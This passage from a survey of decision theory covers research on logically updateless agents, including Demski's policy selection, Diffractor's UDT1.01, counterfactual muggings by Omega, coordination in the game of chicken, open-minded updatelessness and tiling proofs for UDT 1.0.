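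Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives little insight and depends on a careful choice of *f*, which it has no rule for making. The agent has to pick its policy after the market's beliefs have become sensible but before they include the fact the agent should be updateless about.

If *f*(*n*) is too small, the agent bases its decision on prices from a market that has hardly begun to learn. The guarantees of logical induction are little help here because they concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still be one if every price on day 23 were set to zero. They also prove that no program can calculate, for theorems in general, how long a theorem's price will take to come within a given distance of $1. A designer therefore cannot infer from the definition that the prices on any particular early day are good enough for choosing a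 policy.

If *f*(*n*) is too large, the market has already computed Omega's digit and the agent refuses to pay. With a slower-growing *f*, the agent would pay for easier digits too, but would take longer to reach reasonable policies. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays for easier digits has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously.

In some problems there may be no suitable day. Demski imagines a creator who wants an agent to plant flowers and will run its code only if the agent will predictably plant them. The agent would prefer not to plant, but would rather plant than never exist. Policy selection makes it plant if, on day *f*(*n*), the market has not yet settled whether the agent exists. But designers might reasonably give the market axioms about the agent, or data from its sensors, from the start. The agent could then infer that it exists before picking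 a policy, and would see no reason to plant.

A single cut-off also separates facts by how long they take to compute, which may have little to do with which facts the agent should be updateless about. For example, Omega could use a digit that takes a second to compute, while working out whether Omega's predictions are reliable might take a year. Any choice of *f*(*n*) that included the knowledge about Omega in the prior would then also include the digit.

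One reader suggested adding another level, with day *f*(*f*(*n*)) determining how to use day *f*(*n*), which in turn determines how to use day *n*. Someone later replied that each extra level gives more protection against learning a fact too soon, but also gives more power to a worse set of beliefs. They considered the problem unsolvable in full generality, because to know which facts to leave out, one must either have thought about them already or have been lucky in one's choice of prior. Demski was less sure, and would have been surprised to find a principled rule for choosing *f* but also surprised if nothing formal could be said about it.

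Policy selection clearly meets Benson-Tilsen's condition about learning from computations, one of four, because a policy can respond to any price on day *n*. How much the agent knows about its policies' consequences depends on *f*. The agent is updateless only about facts that the market's prices do not yet reflect on day *f*(*n*). Because *f* grows, the agent bases later decisions on beliefs that reflect more mathematics. For any one decision, the prices of day *f*(*n*) amount to a small prior.

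Demski denies that policy selection is just Son of X under another name. In the problems people have studied, the good policies are mostly simple rules, such as "take the action with the highest expected value", which rely on the prices of day *n* for the hard reasoning. Designers could understand an agent that followed such a rule. But the method places no limit on which programs the early market may favour, and Demski would have liked some structure that made good policies legible. Demski also concedes that the agent cannot reconsider its policy after picking one.

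### Thinking as a source of observations

Diffractor (2024), in the ten-part LessWrong series *UDT1.01*, explains why this difficulty is not limited to policy selection. The third post distinguishes plannable from unplanned observations. An observation is plannable if the agent can decide in advance how to respond to it, as it can with rain. Unplanned observations affect what the agent does without its having a plan for them. They include the numbers it calculates to choose a policy, such as the expected utility of paying Omega. Different numbers would have led it to choose a different policy, but no policy determined how it responded to them. In Demski's scheme, the agent can plan for the prices of day *n* but not for those of day *f*(*n*).

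An agent could try to plan for the results of its calculations too. It would then need a much larger table of responses, and filling it in would require further estimates, such as how much an action would be worth in a world where the agent had estimated its influence at 0.03. The agent would not have planned for the results of these estimates. The numbers are already large when the agent plans only for observations. Five yes-or-no observations can come out in 32 ways, so an agent with two possible actions has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, policies that assign an action to each outcome. Describing how an environment responds to every policy takes about that many numbers.

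An agent therefore needs a lot of thinking to form good beliefs about long computations, and the results of that thinking are themselves observations. Diffractor concludes that no agent can plan its response to everything, and proposes a more modest standard. An agent that uses unplanned information should never do worse than if it had committed in advance to actions that depend only on plannable information. Diffractor designed the UDT1.01 algorithm with this standard in mind, but its proof of optimality relies on strong assumptions, and it did not work when Diffractor tried plugging a logical inductor directly into it.

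## Is a fixed logical prior the right thing to look for?

Benson-Tilsen was unsure from the start whether a thin prior was the right goal. Probabilities and utilities are partly subjective, and counterfactuals may be too. If so, the criteria for a good thin prior would depend partly on human judgement, and no theorem could single out the correct one.

The reader who worried about traders that predict badly on purpose agreed, but thought there ought to be a solution if the prior only has to be "not actively bad". This reader considered trust the more pressing problem. A logical inductor is consistent with its later beliefs in the limit, but that gives people no reason to trust its prices at a finite time, even if it worked out everything they know long ago. The person who replied conceded that solving this would probably be more widely useful, but took the changing caring measure as a hint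 that maximising expected utility may be wrong. In that case, there may be no fixed caring measure for a thin prior to capture.

### What if the digit were different?

A thin prior has to give weight to worlds where a digit of π differs from its actual value. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which came mostly out of a discussion with Demski, questions whether such worlds make sense for an agent built on a universal inductor.

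Suppose Omega pays $2 if a distant binary digit of π is 1, provided the agent would have handed over $1 had it been 0. The agent has run its inductor long enough to be nearly certain of the digit. If the digit is 1, the agent expects that Omega will never ask for the $1, so a policy of paying costs it almost nothing, and it adopts that policy and collects $2. If the digit is 0, it refuses to pay and loses nothing. Over many digits, half of them 1, it averages $1 a game, while an agent that always pays averages 50 cents.

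The obvious objection, that the agent would have computed a 0 and refused if the digit had been 0, depends on a world that is hard to describe. A universal inductor runs every efficient trader. Some compute π by well-known algorithms, some by algorithms nobody has invented yet, and some by random sampling. Others work on encrypted data, or check their own work and report an error if anyone changes a bit. To give all of them a different digit, Omega would have to change the mathematics they rely on, then whatever depends on that, until the change had spread to all of mathematics.

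Omega could instead alter only the computations of π that it manages to find. Its prediction then depends on how the agent thinks. Suppose the true digit is 1, and compare two inductors. In the first, traders whose methods Omega overlooks hold most of the money, so when Omega simulates the case where the digit is 0, the inductor still believes it is 1 and adopts the policy of paying. In the second, Omega alters the traders who hold most of the money, so the inductor believes the digit is 0 and refuses. Omega rewards only the first agent, although in reality both know the same digit. *Doubts about Updatelessness* treats this as an unfair problem because Omega is tampering with the agent's beliefs. An agent probably can't control what it would do if someone had convinced it that the Moon was about to hit the Earth.

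This argument is strongest against attempts to recover a thin prior from an inductor that already knows the digit. Eisenstat's prior never contained the digit, so it gives weight to both values without anyone having to alter a trader. However, an agent with such a prior would still have to work out what Omega's simulation of it would compute, and that remains unclear.

### When it pays to look first

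Even where the counterfactual is clear, an agent may do better by learning something before it chooses a policy. In a second example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the agent can look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and has a 75 per cent chance of matching the bit Omega will use. The prize is again $2 and the payment $1.

An agent that always pays can expect 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. But a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 if the auxiliary bit is 1, and 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25 if it is 0. An agent that looks at the bit, and is willing to pay only if it is 1, can expect half of $1.25, or $0.625.

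The gain depends on Omega keeping the auxiliary bit at its actual value when it predicts what the agent would have done. If Omega instead imagines a world where both bits are 0, an agent that refuses to pay when it sees that the auxiliary bit is 0 never wins the prize, but still pays whenever the auxiliary bit is 1 and Omega's bit is 0. Its expected value falls to −$0.125, while always paying is still worth $0.50.

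The general result is a version of the familiar theorem that free information never hurts. Let *x* be information that the predictor holds fixed, and let V(π | *x*) be the expected value of policy π given *x*. Then

E[max over π of V(π | *x*)] ≥ max over π of E[V(π | *x*)]

because an agent that knows *x* can always pick the policy it would have picked without knowing it. An agent should therefore learn everything the predictor will hold fixed before it chooses a policy. The proof uses ordinary probabilities, so it doesn't quite cover logical inductors.

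Demski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a coin of unknown bias. Omega lets the agent watch some practice flips, then asks for $10 on heads or pays $100 on tails. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay only if it estimates the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

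None of this rules out a fixed prior. If the prior includes how Omega makes its predictions, an updateless agent can choose "pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1" before it sees the bit. But it then has to compare policies that cover everything it might learn, and the number of these policies grows very quickly. An agent that first updates on the harmless information has far fewer to compare. The examples also make it harder to say how much mathematics a thin prior should contain, because that depends on what future predictors will hold fixed, and the designers may not know this.

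*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes more broadly that these problems have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about impossible worlds. It also questions whether the caring measure is fixed. When an updateless agent evaluates a policy, it gives no weight to worlds where it chooses a different one, so its caring measure changes at least once.

### Learning to be updateless

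By January 2019, Demski had come to doubt the whole approach. *CDT=EDT=UDT* calls attempts to turn mathematical uncertainty into something "static" that UDT can use "likely doomed to failure", and gives Benson-Tilsen's post as an example.

Demski calls a theory of rationality static if it describes what perfect reasoning looks like in a given situation, and dynamic if it describes how a reasoner improves. Probability theory is static. One argument for it is that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. An agent that is still working out the mathematics can't avoid all such bets, but it can satisfy logical induction, a dynamic theory that requires only that no efficient trader make unlimited profits. UDT is static because it needs a fixed prior, and Demski wanted to know what its dynamic counterpart would be. An agent following that counterpart would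 have no thin prior and would have to learn when to act as if it had not updated.

A logical inductor makes this difficult because it cannot doubt what its traders have computed. Once they have worked out a digit, it can't consider that it might be inside Omega's simulation, with the calculation altered. Demski saw some hope in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where Omega shows the agent a full large box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the small one. An agent that would take both never sees the full box, so it has no direct experience of taking both. But it can calculate that it would take both, and can observe that Omega never offers it a full box. From this, it could learn that its policy is costing it money. Demski could not turn this idea into a working algorithm, and later added a note withdrawing support for this direction, though not for most of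 the specific observations.

Demski had already described a partly learned substitute in 2017. In *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, an agent faces an infinite sequence of decision problems and has a finite list of strategies. Before each problem, it calculates the average utility each strategy would have given it so far. It keeps its current strategy unless another's average is higher by at least a small margin ε, which prevents endless switching. If each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually become negligible, the agent's average utility ends up no more than ε below that of the best strategy on the list.

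Suppose the agent faces a series of muggings, each decided by the next digit of π, with the usual stakes. If half of the digits are even, paying has the higher average payoff, so the agent learns to pay without using a thin prior. It pays even when it knows the current digit, because it judges strategies by their record over the whole sequence.

But the result depends on which problems the sequence contains. If we keep only the rounds where the digit is odd, paying averages −$100 and the agent learns to refuse, even though those rounds are unchanged. Demski notes that the sequence acts much like a prior, because it determines the range of possibilities the agent prepares for. A broader sequence seems safer, but Demski had no notion of a universal one. The method also assumes a way to calculate what each strategy would have earned, and ignores cases where one early decision has permanent effects.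 It avoids the need for a thin prior, but designers face a similar choice about which sequence to use.

Some people disagreed that learning should come first. People recognised that cats pursue goals long before they knew about evolution. Similarly, it may be easier to understand what a single good decision looks like before studying the process that produces good decision-makers. On that view, a static theory is still worth looking for, though it need not be a thin prior.

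### Agents that decide before they look

Demski also worries about how agents deal with one another. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless agent does well against one that updates, because it can commit to driving straight, and the other driver then does best to swerve. This advantage disappears against another updateless agent. Each wants to commit first and have the other respond, so each tries to choose its policy before learning the other's. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a policy is also harder than choosing an action, and the race leaves less time for it.

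Agents that learn can use past games to predict each other. Demski suspects that coordination requires something like this, even if the agents only imagine the past games. But many patterns of play are stable in a repeated game, and some are bad for everyone.

A thin prior would not obviously help different agents coordinate. A single agent can coordinate with its later versions because they all use the same prior, but two agents built by different people may well start from different ones. If neither learns anything before choosing a policy, neither can find out the other's prior. Demski still thought it sensible to be updateless about ordinary facts, but no longer about mathematical ones, and was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

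Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, disputes that very capable agents will avoid conflict simply by being updateless. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, listed coordination and logical updatelessness among UDT's unsolved problems and wrote that he was "really not sure" it was on the right track.

A commenter on Dai's post gives a reason not to blame fixed priors alone. In the game of Chicken, any sensible agent swerves if the other car has a rock at the wheel, which cannot swerve. Suppose an ideal decision theory always led to a single outcome. Two agents that followed it would have to share the advantage equally, perhaps by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against such an agent than a copy of the agent would. It seems that no decision procedure can be best against every opponent,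 whether or not it uses a fixed prior.

### How long should an agent trust its early beliefs?

Suppose Omega comes back every week with the same odd digit and asks for another $100. Had the digit been even, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. By the agent's original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever, although it worked out long ago that an even digit is logically impossible.

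Strange possibilities in the prior can have the same lasting effect. Suppose an agent's prior assigns probability one half to a world run by lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse Omega to earn the lizards' reward, however clear it is that the lizards don't exist. An agent that updates would stop considering them. Lizards that punish updating might cancel out those that reward it, but the designers of a broad prior could not count on this.

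Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal to let an agent revise its prior in some cases, such as when it thinks of a new possibility or changes its mind about how priors should be set. For example, designers may be unsure which of two priors they endorse, but the AI system they are building could find out. They would presumably want it to act on the answer instead of compromising between the two forever. This approach gives up the fixed prior and keeps updatelessness only where the agent endorses the beliefs behind it. But nobody has a general rule for telling safe revisions from unsafe ones, and a predictor could reward or punish an agent for revising its prior, just as it can for anything else.

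Cole Wyeth is more critical, objecting in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that an updateless agent "may follow a stupid strategy forever" because it was once wrong about mathematics. Theorists also disagree about how early the prior should be fixed. In the strictest version, the agent honours commitments it would have made before it existed, knowing only what pure reason could tell it about the universe.

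Wyeth considers two remedies. One is a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent has become intelligent. This prior would still be fixed, and Wyeth doesn't know how to build it. The other is Son of EDT, the replacement that an agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) would pick for itself. The agent can use all the mathematics it has learned so far to make that choice, so it needs no thin prior. But if it can rewrite itself as soon as it is switched on, it may do so while it still knows almost nothing. It may also become a program that its designers can't understand, which Benson-Tilsen wanted to avoid.

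A follow-up, *Pitfalls of building UDT agents*, extends the objection to agents with no uncertainty about mathematics, so a good thin prior would not be enough to answer it. The follow-up recommends building agents that update at least until they know more than we do.

### Can an updateless agent trust itself?

The work on self-trust by Demski and colleagues stays closer to Benson-Tilsen's original aim. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent with that property does not want to remove it from its later versions. Their proof for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once was too easy to be informative, so they also study UDT 1.0, Dai's first version of the theory. A UDT 1.0 agent chooses one action at a time. When it makes an observation, it picks the action with the highest expected utility under its original prior.

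Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of what it pressed the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. The agent would then have a reason to rewrite itself, so the proof has to exclude such cases.

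Under several such assumptions, Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. They assume that each rewrite changes only one of the agent's responses, and is worth exactly as much as giving that response without a rewrite. The agent must also know that it will follow UDT 1.0, but it can trust its choices without knowing what they will be.

The proof assumes that the agent values its future choice at least as highly as it would if it had already worked out which choice was best. This comes close to requiring the agent to know all the mathematics relevant to its own decisions, though the proof does not require it to know all of mathematics. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They regard it as a weakness because an agent with limited computing time usually has no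 such knowledge.

To drop the assumption, they would start from logical induction, which brings back the problem of unreliable early beliefs. UDT would also need probabilities for very long sentences to weigh up what the agent might later come to believe. If thinking counts as a source of observations, the agent observes its whole new state of belief, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is far longer than any the inductor has yet assigned a probability to.

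Eisenstat has proposed Bayesian Logical Induction to deal with the size problem. It adds rules for beliefs about these very long sentences, so that changes in the market can be treated as ordinary Bayesian updates on observations. This is closer in one respect to a thin prior than policy selection is, because the agent's early beliefs would cover the possible results of its later thinking. But it does not make those early beliefs more sensible. The agent would also have to act as if it had updated whenever that did no harm, as in the example with the practice flips, and would need reasonable beliefs about the consequences of its actions.

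Demski and colleagues suggest further rules for this purpose. Under one of them, due to Soto, an agent that believes a general statement must believe its instances to the same extent, including instances too long for the market to have priced. They conjecture that some combination of these rules would allow a version of UDT 1.0 for agents that are uncertain about mathematics, and a more realistic proof that such agents trust themselves. An earlier attempt by Soto and Demski in 2023 produced a version of UDT that they consider "not a very good one", but it did not produce such a proof.
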